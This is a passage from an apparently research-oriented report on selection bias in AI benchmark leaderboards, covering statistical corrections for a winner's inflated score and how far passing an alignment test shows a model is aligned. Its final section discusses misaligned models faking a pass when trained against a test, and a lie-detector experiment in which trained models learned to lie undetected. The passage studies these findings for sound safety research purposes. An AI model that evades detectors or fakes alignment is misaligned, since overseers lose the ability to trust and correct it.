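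The correlation also depends on the training method. Yang and Chen trained most of their families on example answers, and the typical correlations on the ranked score were between 0.42 and 0.58. The typical correlation was 0.81 for a family trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which changed the original model less. The correlation for a developer's hidden variants could fall anywhere in this range or outside it.

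On Arena, similarity between variants gives little protection against selection bias. Different visitors judge each variant, so chance affects the scores of even identical copies separately, as the Aya experiment showed. Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public votes and found correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same developers, consistent with zero. They caution that this partly reflects how the site pairs models and calculates scores.

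### An audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied their method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than a neighbouring model from another developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the developer had tried only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, whereas the usual one-sided test requires 1.64.

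This shows only that the benchmark could not separate the models; the higher-ranked ones may still have been better. Neighbours on a list of 395 models will usually have similar scores. Hidden selection could change the result for only the three remaining claims, which were the top three. Yang and Chen tested these claims by assuming 27 hidden variants, the number Meta tested on Arena. There is no evidence that the developers of these models tried that many.

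The leading model was 2.61 standard errors ahead. For that lead to survive 27 hidden variants, the correlation between the variants would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. Among the 12 public families that Yang and Chen measured on the same six-benchmark average, the highest minimum correlation was 0.79. Four other public families exceeded 0.85 on a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, but that does not show how closely their six-benchmark averages would be correlated. With the same allowance and a correlation of 0.56, the lead would survive eight variants. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors would not survive three.

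The second-placed model led by 3.26 standard errors over a rival so similar to it that Yang and Chen's formula did not apply. The lead was still significant under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tries and is valid however correlated the tries are. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant under all the main adjustments for 27 variants. Large leads can therefore be convincing even without a full record of the unsuccessful variants.

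Public records show that repeated submission is common. Developers made 10,019 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six per organisation, and 3.2% of organisations made at least 27. Yang and Chen do not treat these totals as the number of candidates behind any particular model, since an organisation may submit unrelated models or may test variants elsewhere. They suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results.

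### When each result guides the next attempt

Developers often do not fix the list of candidates in advance. They look at the results, change the training and try again. Arena's private tests can help with this because the operators share conversations that developers can use to improve their models. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover candidates created in response to benchmark results.

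Adaptive reuse of a test, in which earlier results shape later attempts, can inflate scores much more than picking the best of a fixed list of attempts. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, without knowing the correct answers, and sees each set's score. The best set will score about 55.6% on average. If the person instead reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then submits the majority answer to each question, this final set will score about 64%. The person still knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on a fresh test.

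The trick works because each score gives a little information about the secret answers, and the majority vote combines that information. Counting 101 submissions greatly understates the amount of selection, because the final answers depend on 100 results of "above half" or "below half", and the person could have ended up submitting any of up to 2^100 sets. In general, with n questions, the inflation from k attempts fixed in advance grows roughly as √(log k / n), while adaptive attempts can raise it to roughly √(k / n).

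One defence is to reveal less about the test. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a procedure that answers many questions about a held-out test without letting people gradually fit their models to it. The developer has a training set, while a separate program keeps the held-out set. For each new model, the program compares the results on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, which has random noise added, the program returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result, also with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

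The noise makes each answer depend very little on any one held-out example, so the person cannot learn enough about individual examples to exploit them. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number of times the training and held-out sets disagree. In a demonstration with random labels that no model could predict, ordinary reuse of the held-out set made a model look about 63% accurate. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

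The guarantee assumes that both sets are random samples from the same population. This condition is hard to meet for language models because their training data rarely resemble a sample of benchmark questions. An operator could meet it by randomly splitting a pool of questions and publishing one part for developers to practise on.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler procedure for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the same entrant's previous best by at least a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. An entrant submitting random guesses would soon stop seeing new scores and could no longer tell which sets of guesses scored above 50%.

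For k submissions and n questions, the Ladder's error in an entrant's best score is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), even if the entrant adapts to every result. This grows far more slowly with k than the worst case for an ordinary leaderboard. However, entrants do not learn about small improvements, or how badly a failed attempt did. Another version sets the margin automatically, based on the noise in the difference between two submissions. Arena's fresh votes replace the test data, whereas the Ladder limits what developers can learn from it.

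### What replications found

By the late 2010s, researchers had been reusing the same image-recognition tests for years, and many suspected that much of the apparent progress was adaptation to those tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

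But the models ranked in almost the same order on both tests, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If newer models had gained mainly through adaptive overfitting to the old test, their lead over older models should have shrunk on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

Part of that difficulty came from selection bias in the replication. The team matched new images to the originals using the share of human labellers who agreed that an image showed the object in its label. With few labellers per image, that share was noisy, so some images looked clearer than they were. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that correcting for this left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

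*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) found a similar result on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Entrants could check their scores repeatedly on a public leaderboard, but a separate, hidden test decided the final ranking. Comparing the two sets of scores across more than 100 competitions showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

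*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offered an explanation. Image models agreed with one another far more than their accuracy alone would predict, and similar models give a developer fewer separate chances to benefit from luck. Suppose two models each get 70% on a 500-question test. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.9 points. If exactly one of them is right on only 5% of the questions, the standard error is 1 point. For the same reason, Yang and Chen's 27 tries amount to fewer than 27 independent ones. Similarity cannot give the same protection on Arena, because similar models there face different questions and different judges.

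The evidence for language models is more mixed. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The leading models did about as well on these as on the originals, but some other model families did consistently worse, by up to 8 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation caused some of the gap. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from developers repeatedly choosing whichever variant scored best.

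Singh and colleagues trained models on different proportions of Arena data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show the same gain in human votes. It does show that training on leaderboard data can make a model much better at that style of test without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

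## Correcting the score of a selected system

A winner's score usually overstates its quality, but a buyer or regulator still needs a number to act on. Four corrections can provide one, in addition to the bootstrap adjustment for leaderboards. They estimate the quality of the chosen system, or of the systems that a selection method tends to pick. Most of the examples use a winner that scored 76% on a 500-task test, with independent errors and a standard error of 2.05 points for every system.

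### Testing the winner on fresh tasks

The simplest correction is to choose the system on one set of tasks and score it on another. A developer without new tasks can split the old ones:

1. Divide the 500 tasks at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half and pick one.
3. Score the chosen system on the second half, and report that result with its ordinary confidence interval.

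The winner's luck came from the first half of the data, so it does not carry over to the second. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews the methods for this problem and shows that the ordinary interval computed on the second half is valid whichever system wins. The developer does not have to specify how the choice was made, so they can study the first half for weeks and drop candidates on a hunch.

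The two halves have to be independent. If both contain coding tasks from the same repository, a system that happens to suit that repository will get an inflated score on both. Keeping all tasks from a repository in the same half avoids this.

Splitting the tasks makes both the reported score and the choice of system less reliable. The standard error of the score is 2.9 points on 250 tasks, compared with 2.05 on 500. If two systems have true pass rates of 70% and 72%, the better one is chosen about 76% of the time on 500 tasks but only 69% of the time on 250.

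Someone who has only a published table of scores cannot split the tasks. Neufeld and colleagues describe an alternative called data thinning. In its simplest version, the analyst draws random noise for each system, with a standard deviation equal to the score's standard error. Adding the noise to the score gives one version for choosing a system, and subtracting it gives another for reporting. If the original errors are normal and the standard error is right, the two versions have independent errors. Each has a standard error of 2.9 points, the same as if the analyst had split the tasks in half. For systems that attempted the same tasks, the noise needs the same correlations between systems as the original errors.

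The fresh half gives an unbiased score only if its results do not affect the choice. Suppose ten systems are equally good, and the developer checks the top two on the fresh half and publishes the better score. That score will be 1.6 points too high on average. If the developer checks all ten and publishes the best score, it will be 4.5 points too high on average, more than the 3.2 points from choosing and scoring on all 500 tasks. The reusable holdout described earlier allows more than one look by limiting what each look reveals.

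### Shrinking the score toward the other candidates

Shrinkage needs no new tasks. It uses what is known about candidates in general, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose that true quality among candidates follows a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 3. Scores then vary partly because quality varies (a variance of 9) and partly because of error (a variance of 2.05², or 4.2). Quality accounts for 9 / 13.2 of the variation, or 68%, so on average 68% of a system's distance from 70 is real. A winner that scored 76 has an estimated quality of

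70 + 0.68 × (76 − 70) = 74.1.

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which gives a 95% range of 70.8 to 77.4.

In practice the analyst has to estimate the prior, usually from the scores of all the candidates. This approach is called empirical Bayes. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined a formula that avoids estimating the prior directly. If the errors are normal with standard error σ,

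E[Q | S = s] = s + σ² × d/ds log m(s),

where m(s) is the density of scores among all candidates, or roughly how common scores near s are. Above the peak of the distribution, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. In the example the slope at 76 is −0.45. Multiplying by 4.2 gives −1.9, and the estimate is again 74.1.

A review of methods in genetics, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, explains how to estimate m by sorting the scores into bins of equal width, counting the scores in each bin and fitting a smooth curve to the counts. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies the formula to a comparison of gene activity in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. The gene with the largest difference had a score of 5.29, which the formula reduced to 4.09.

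That study had thousands of genes, but a leaderboard may have only ten systems, and the winner is always in the tail of the distribution, where the slope is hardest to estimate. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) adds that a carelessly smoothed curve may not match any possible prior, in which case the result is not a Bayesian estimate. With few systems, it is safer to assume a normal distribution and estimate only its mean and spread.

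The standard version also assumes that the scores have independent errors, as *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out. Systems that attempt the same tasks share much of their error, and shrinkage should remove only the part specific to each system. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.75 and a large group of candidates averages 70, the estimate for the winner should be about 75.4, so the formula for independent errors would subtract too much from the winner's score.

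Choosing the comparison group takes judgement. Shrinking the score of a new model from a large laboratory toward the average for several hundred hobbyists' variants would probably underrate the model. Efron calls this problem "relevance".

### Why the Bayesian estimate ignores selection

The estimate of 74.1 would be the same whether the developer had tested one system or tested 100 and kept the best. This seems wrong, since the best score out of 100 probably owes more to luck than the score of a system picked at random. The statistician A. P. Dawid described the problem in 1994, and *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) re-examined it for medical treatments selected for their extreme results.

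The mathematics is short. Let D = 1 mean that the developer chose the system. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible quality Q, given the scores S and the choice, is proportional to

p(D = 1 | S, Q) × p(S | Q) × p(Q).

If the developer looked only at the scores, p(D = 1 | S, Q) is the same for every value of Q, so it cancels and leaves the ordinary posterior, the probability of each quality given the scores.

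Candidates that score 76 have an average quality of 74.1, whether or not they win. Those that win do so because their rivals score lower, and with a known prior and independent errors, a rival's low score gives no information about the winner's quality.

Shrinkage accounts for the winner's curse. If a developer draws ten candidates from this population and picks the top scorer, the winner's score will average 75.6 and its true quality 73.8. The 1.8-point difference is luck, and shrinkage subtracts 1.8 points on average. The best of 100 would average a higher score, and shrinkage would subtract more.

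The result requires the exact score. Someone who knows only that a system scored above 75 has to average over all the scores it might have had, and in that case the selection rule matters. The result also requires that nobody discarded other scores for the same system. If a developer reran the test until the system reached 76, the discarded runs are also evidence about its quality, so the formula for a single score no longer applies.

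The prior also has to describe the candidates as they were before selection. Suppose that many developers each test ten variants from the population above and publish only the best. The published scores will average 75.6 with a standard deviation of 2.1. An analyst who treats the published systems as unselected will subtract the error variance of 4.2 from the observed variance of 4.5 and conclude that nearly all the systems have a true score close to 75.6. The analyst will then estimate 75.6 instead of 74.1 for a system that scored 76, because the calculation shrinks the score toward an average that selection had already inflated.

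An analyst who knows that every published score is the best of ten can correct for the selection. The analyst can use the average and spread of the published scores to calculate that the population of scores before selection has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 3.6. But this requires knowing the number of variants, which developers rarely disclose.

Senn found the dependence on the prior "disturbing" even without hidden candidates. In a later post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), he suggested treating the prior as uncertain, which partly restores the intuition that selection matters. If nobody knows where the candidates are centred, there is little reason to shrink a lone score of 76, but good reason to shrink it when nine rivals score around 70, because the rivals' scores are evidence about the prior. Senn thinks it useful to look at the problem from the perspective of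 both schools of statistics, and does not conclude that either is right.

### Conditioning on having won

Some analysts would rather not rely on a prior. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, in *Inference on Winners* (2024), instead ask what scores a system of a given quality would produce on the occasions when it wins. For independent errors with a known standard error, the method works as follows:

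1. Take the runner-up's score, l. Since the winner won, its score must be above l.
2. For each possible true pass rate μ, work out the distribution of the winner's score given that it is above l. This is a normal curve centred on μ with everything below l cut off.
3. Keep every μ for which the observed score is not in the top or bottom 2.5% of that distribution. These values form the 95% confidence interval.
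4. As a single estimate, report the μ for which the observed score is exactly the median. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

The next table applies these steps to the winner that scored 76. The uncorrected 95% interval is 72.0 to 80.0.

| Runner-up's score | Lead in tasks | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.0 | 20 | 75.9 | 71.1 to 80.0 |
| 75.0 | 5 | 73.7 | 60.3 to 79.7 |
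| 75.8 | 1 | 61.6 | below 0 to 78.1 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, because it would have won even with ordinary luck. But with a lead of one task, the method cannot rule out any low pass rate. A system with a true pass rate of 60% would almost never score above 75.8, but when it did, it would usually do so by very little, so a score of 76 would be expected. Because the method conditions on the win, it does not account for how unlikely that win would be for such a system. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind have infinite width on average.

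*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simpler form of the method for testing whether the winner beats a fixed standard. Suppose the company's current system passes 72% of tasks. A system's p-value is the chance that a system with a true pass rate of 72% would score at least as high as it did. The winner's p-value is 0.026. The winner passes the conditional test at the 5% level if its p-value is less than 5% of the next smallest. If the runner-up scored 70, its p-value is 0.84, the ratio is 0.03 and the winner passes. If the runner-up scored 75, its p-value is 0.072, the ratio is 0.36 and the winner fails. The Bonferroni correction for ten systems requires a p-value below 0.005, so the winner fails it in both cases. The conditional test can do better than Bonferroni only when the other systems are clearly below the standard.

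The hybrid version by Andrews and colleagues prevents the very wide intervals. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the method first builds conservative intervals that hold for all the candidates at once, then keeps the conditional interval inside the winner's conservative one. If there are ten systems and the analyst assigns a tenth of the 5% error allowance to the conservative intervals, the winner's lower limit cannot fall below about 68.9, even when the winner leads by only one task.

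Even when the winner is clear, the hybrid interval stays slightly wider than the uncorrected one, because the method has already used part of its error allowance (*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024). The method still requires normal errors whose variances and correlations the analyst knows or can estimate.

The hybrid also gives up conditional coverage, under which 95% of intervals contain the winner's true value for each possible winner. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid has only unconditional coverage, under which the 95% is an average over all the systems that might have won.

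Neufeld and colleagues show the difference in a simulation where one candidate has a true value of 4, the others have true values of 0, and the standard error is 1. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 85% of the time overall, but never when the wrong candidate won. With a Bonferroni correction, coverage was 98% overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate won. A buyer who relied on those intervals would be most overconfident after choosing the wrong system. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional coverage. They accept that it can be so demanding that almost nothing can be learned from the data, and that the weaker guarantee of overall coverage may then be more realistic.

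Other methods get shorter intervals by holding some information back from the choice. In data carving, the developer picks the winner on part of the tasks, as in sample splitting, but then estimates its score from all of them, conditional on its win in the first part. This always makes better use of the data than splitting, but ready-made software is scarce. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the choice slightly random. Chance then helps decide whether a near-tied system wins, so the win is less informative and more information is left for the estimate. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues report shorter intervals than existing methods give, with choices nearly as good as taking the top scorers, and suggest leaderboards as one use.

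All the conditional methods require a selection rule precise enough to put into a formula, such as choosing the system with the highest score. They can't be used if a team chose a system because it liked the answers and the score was also good, since that rule is too vague.

### Reporting what the procedure delivers

The corrections so far apply to one chosen system. A company that regularly searches for better model instructions (prompts) may care more about how well its searches work in general. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity to estimate as the average performance on fresh questions of whatever configuration a search with a given budget returns. A configuration might be a prompt, a set of worked examples or a setting such as the amount of randomness in the answers.

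Their method, SIREN, starts when the search has ended:

1. Freeze the shortlist of configurations that the search kept.
2. Take a pool of questions that played no part in the search, and split it randomly in half.
3. Score every configuration on the first half, and turn the scores into weights. A configuration with score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/τ). The smaller the value of τ, the more weight goes to the top scorer.
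4. Average the configurations' scores on the second half, using those weights. The result is the expected score of someone who picks one configuration at random with those probabilities.
5. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
6. To get a confidence interval, randomly reweight the questions 2,000 times. The calculation allows for each question's effect on the weights as well as on the final scores.

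Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. They used 11 open models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and DSPy, an automatic prompt-writing tool). For each of the 176 combinations of subject, model, budget and method, they asked whether tuning had improved on the default configuration. The table compares the answers with a reference value they calculated by applying SIREN's rule to 100,000 random splits.

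| Subject and search method | Winner's score above reference (points) | Correct verdicts from winner's score | Correct verdicts from SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

For example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default configuration. After a mid-sized DSPy search, the best configuration scored 21.4%, an apparent improvement. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, the same as the reference, so a company that relied on that estimate would have kept the default.

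The reference favours SIREN, so these results are weaker evidence against reporting the winner's score than they look. In the main experiments, τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1. With ten configurations, one that scored 10 points above all the others would get a weight of 10.9%, against 9.9% for each of the rest, so the reference is close to the average quality of the shortlist. A company that deploys its top scorer would expect to do better than that average, so much of the gap in the table comes from a different way of choosing rather than from luck in the winner's score.

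Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they judge each method by the rule it actually uses. Judged this way, the winner's score had a typical error of 0.22 points and SIREN had one of 0.24, and each gave the correct verdict in 165 of the 176 cases. A single split into two halves did worse, with a typical error of 1.28 points and 126 correct verdicts.

That comparison has the opposite fault because it treats the observed table of results as the truth. Any luck in the table counts as quality, so the winner's score looks more accurate than it is. If ten equally good configurations with independent errors were tested on about 1,100 law questions, the winner's score would be about 2 points too high, although configurations of the same model usually share much of their error.

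A simulation in the same paper avoids both problems by giving every configuration the same true quality, so the correct answer is the same however a configuration is chosen. With 500 test questions and 50 configurations, the winner's score was 4.29 points too high on average. Its 95% interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high. Intervals based on SIREN contained the true value about 95% of the time.

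Setting τ near zero would bring SIREN closer to what companies do, but its intervals become less reliable when the leading configurations are nearly tied, because a tiny change in the data can change the winner. Near-ties cause trouble in the conditional method for much the same reason. In another simulation, always taking the top scorer on each split lowered the coverage of the 95% intervals to 89.8%, while the smoother weights kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

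SIREN's formal guarantee also covers less than the original target, because it applies only to the shortlist from one completed search. Another search might have produced a better or worse shortlist, and the developer has to repeat the whole search to measure that variation. Zhang and colleagues did this for one model on the law questions, with five sets of development questions and two searches on each. The configurations that these searches returned scored 35.2% on average, close to SIREN's estimate of 35.0% from a single search. But on the same fresh questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the single search's weighted shortlist and the repeated searches ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, which is too wide to show that the two targets are equivalent.

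### What each correction needs

| Correction | Other candidates' results | Extra data | Prior | Known selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | No | Yes, new tasks or a held-back part of the old ones | No | No, provided the fresh results do not affect the choice |
| Shrinkage | Yes, unless the prior comes from elsewhere | No | Yes | Only if some candidates or scores are hidden |
| Conditional inference | At least the runner-up's score; all of them for the hybrid | No | No | Yes |
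| SIREN | Yes, question by question for the whole shortlist | Yes, a separate pool of questions | No | Yes, the analyst sets it |

An outsider who sees one published score and nothing about the other candidates can use only the first method, testing the system on new tasks. It is also the only one of the four methods that still works if the developer hid some variants or chose among them for reasons it never recorded. A developer with complete records can combine methods. For example, if a fresh test is small and its score is too noisy to use alone, the developer can shrink that score.

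None of the four methods can correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. They remove errors that would average out to zero over many repetitions of the test, which a fault in the test itself would not. Suppose that answers have leaked into the candidates' training data and raised some scores more than others, and that these gains vary as much as true quality does but are unrelated to it. A developer picks the top scorer and tests it on enough fresh questions from the same leaked source to make random error negligible. If it scores 6 points above the average candidate, about 3 of those points will come from quality and 3 from leaked answers. A second fresh test from that source would give the same result, and estimates of quality from shrinkage, conditional inference and SIREN would also include the gain from leaked answers.

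## What passing an alignment test shows about a model

A safety gate usually gives a pass or fail instead of a score, so the corrections for scores do not carry over directly. The question is still how good the systems that passed are. For an alignment test, this depends on how common aligned models were among the candidates and how much more likely they are to pass than misaligned ones.

### The odds after a pass

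The base rate is the share of candidates that are aligned before anyone tests them. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after passing = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it is not. With A for "aligned" and M for "misaligned", the rule is

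P(A | pass) / P(M | pass) = [P(A) / P(M)] × [P(pass | A) / P(pass | M)].

Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass its alignment test. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, while 900 are misaligned and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% probability of being aligned. Multiplying the base-rate odds (10/90, or 1/9) by the likelihood ratio (90/10, or 9) gives the same result, odds of 1.

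The table gives the chance that a passing model is aligned for other values.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 9 | Likelihood ratio 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |

If aligned models are rare and the test is weak, a pass barely raises the chance that a model is aligned. With a base rate of 1% and a ratio of 2, the chance rises from 1% to about 2%. A failure can be much more informative. In the 10% example, a model that fails has only a 1.2% chance of being aligned.

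The pass rates affect the probability only through their ratio, but they also determine how many candidates the developer must test to get a pass. A very strict test that 9% of aligned models and 1% of misaligned ones pass also has a ratio of 9. The developer would need to test about 56 candidates on average to get one pass, compared with 5.6 for the original test.

### Discarding failures or training against the test

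In the 10% example, 82% of candidates fail. The developer could discard each failed model and train a new one with another idea from the list until one passes. Or it could add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, so that training pushes the model toward a pass. In 2025, alignment researchers debated which approach is safer, using this example.

The case for discarding models that fail follows from probability theory. The chance that the first n − 1 models fail and the nth is an aligned model that passes is 0.82^(n−1) × 0.09. The chance that the first n − 1 fail and the nth is a misaligned model that passes is the same, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many tries it took. Repeated use does not weaken the test, because the developer did not make any of the models with the test in mind.

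The argument against training on the test is a conjecture that training can make misaligned models pass without making them aligned. Suppose that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with almost the same parameters that passes. Training changes the parameters in small steps, so the shortest way to avoid the penalty may be to move to the parameters of the model that passes. If all models then pass, whether aligned or not, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the developer's estimate at the base rate of 10%.

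A reply to this argument pointed out that the training method affects both terms of the product. Writing o for odds and LR for the likelihood ratio,

o(A | pass, method) = o(A | method) × LR(method).

Training against the test may lower the ratio but raise the base rate, and the chance that a passing model is aligned depends only on the ratio multiplied by the base-rate odds. Suppose training cuts the ratio from 9 to 1.5. If it also raises the base rate from 10% to 40%, a passing model is aligned 50% of the time, the same as if the developer had only discarded failures. If the base rate rises to 60%, the figure is 69%, which is better than discarding failures. If it rises only to 20%, the figure is 27%, which is worse.

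The base rate of aligned models could rise if training pressure to pass the test comes early, before the model can fake a pass and while its values are still easy to change. The same pressure late in training might only teach the model to fake a pass. The result also depends on how close misaligned models that pass are to those that fail, which of them the rest of the training objective already favours, and whether aligned models are close by too.

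The ratio can even fall below 1. If a test rewards models for admitting few mistakes, an aligned model that admits small faults may fail while a dishonest one passes. Filtering on that test would be worse than taking the first model trained. Filtering also depends on budget, because a developer that can afford only one or two large training runs will probably end up with no model that passes.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on a small part of it. The detector reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They then simulated human preferences that usually favored the deceptive answer when the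 detector missed the lie and the truthful answer when the detector caught it.

Both outcomes in the debate occurred with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and gets a reward for each. The model lied in 8% of its answers when trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies, but in 93% when the detector caught 57%. In the second case, almost all of its answers got past the detector. A method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. Stronger penalties for moving away from the original model also reduced lying, bringing the rate down toward zero with a detector that caught about 70% of lies.

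The experiment measured the share of lies on one dataset, not alignment, and the models had already received ordinary honesty training. The simulated preferences rewarded undetected lies by design. Even so, the experiment shows that a mostly honest model and a mostly lying one can both pass a detector used in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check which kind of model has passed.

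### Picking the best of many answers

An older paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), compares selection with training directly, although it selects answers rather than whole models. It uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgments and trains smaller proxy models to predict which answers the gold model would score higher. It then compares two ways of raising the proxy score. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning trains the language model with the proxy score as its reward.

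With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects the damage from optimizing too far. Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then checked it with up to 60,000 answers per question.

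Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so equal divergence does not mean equal pressure on the judge. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

This is compatible with the claim that filtering is safe, because best-of-n is a different kind of filter. A developer that stops at the first pass holds every candidate to the same standard, so with independent tries and a known base rate, extra tries do not change the odds that the passing model is aligned. Best-of-n takes the highest score, so as n grows, the winner increasingly comes from the range where the judge's errors are largest. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Regressional Goodhart with normal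 errors would slow the gains but not reverse them.

Real developers fall somewhere between the two, because they often prefer higher scores to a bare pass and repair candidates that fail.

Later studies found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate judge, and found that it had half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the amount of preference data limits the gain. If the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain is at most

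σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons that the judge can learn from, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation cannot help without more data, and data help slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

In their experiments, the best gold score grew roughly with √log M, both for best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and for a reweighting of the same answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They did not train a model by reinforcement learning, and with the smallest judge, log M fitted the data about as well as √log M. The results still suggest that selection and training are both limited by how much information the judge has.

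None of this work covers a model that deliberately manipulates its judge. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The 50% figure for repeated tries also assumes that the developer knows the base rate, which nobody does in practice. Training ideas also tend to work or fail together, because they come from the same community and rely on similar data and methods.

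Suppose we are equally likely to be in a hopeful world, where 20% of the ideas produce an aligned model, or a bleak world, where none do. The average base rate is still 10%, and the test is still right 90% of the time.

1. Find the pass rates. In the hopeful world, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of models pass. In the bleak world, 10% do.
2. Find the share of passing models that are aligned. It is 0.18 / 0.26 = 69% in the hopeful world and zero in the bleak one.
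3. Suppose that the first model passes. That is evidence for the hopeful world, whose probability rises from 50% to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.10) = 72%. The model is aligned with probability 0.72 × 0.69 = 50%, as before.
4. Suppose instead that the developer keeps trying until a model passes. This will happen eventually in either world, so the existence of a passing model is no evidence about which world it is. The probability of alignment is 0.5 × 0.69 = 35%.
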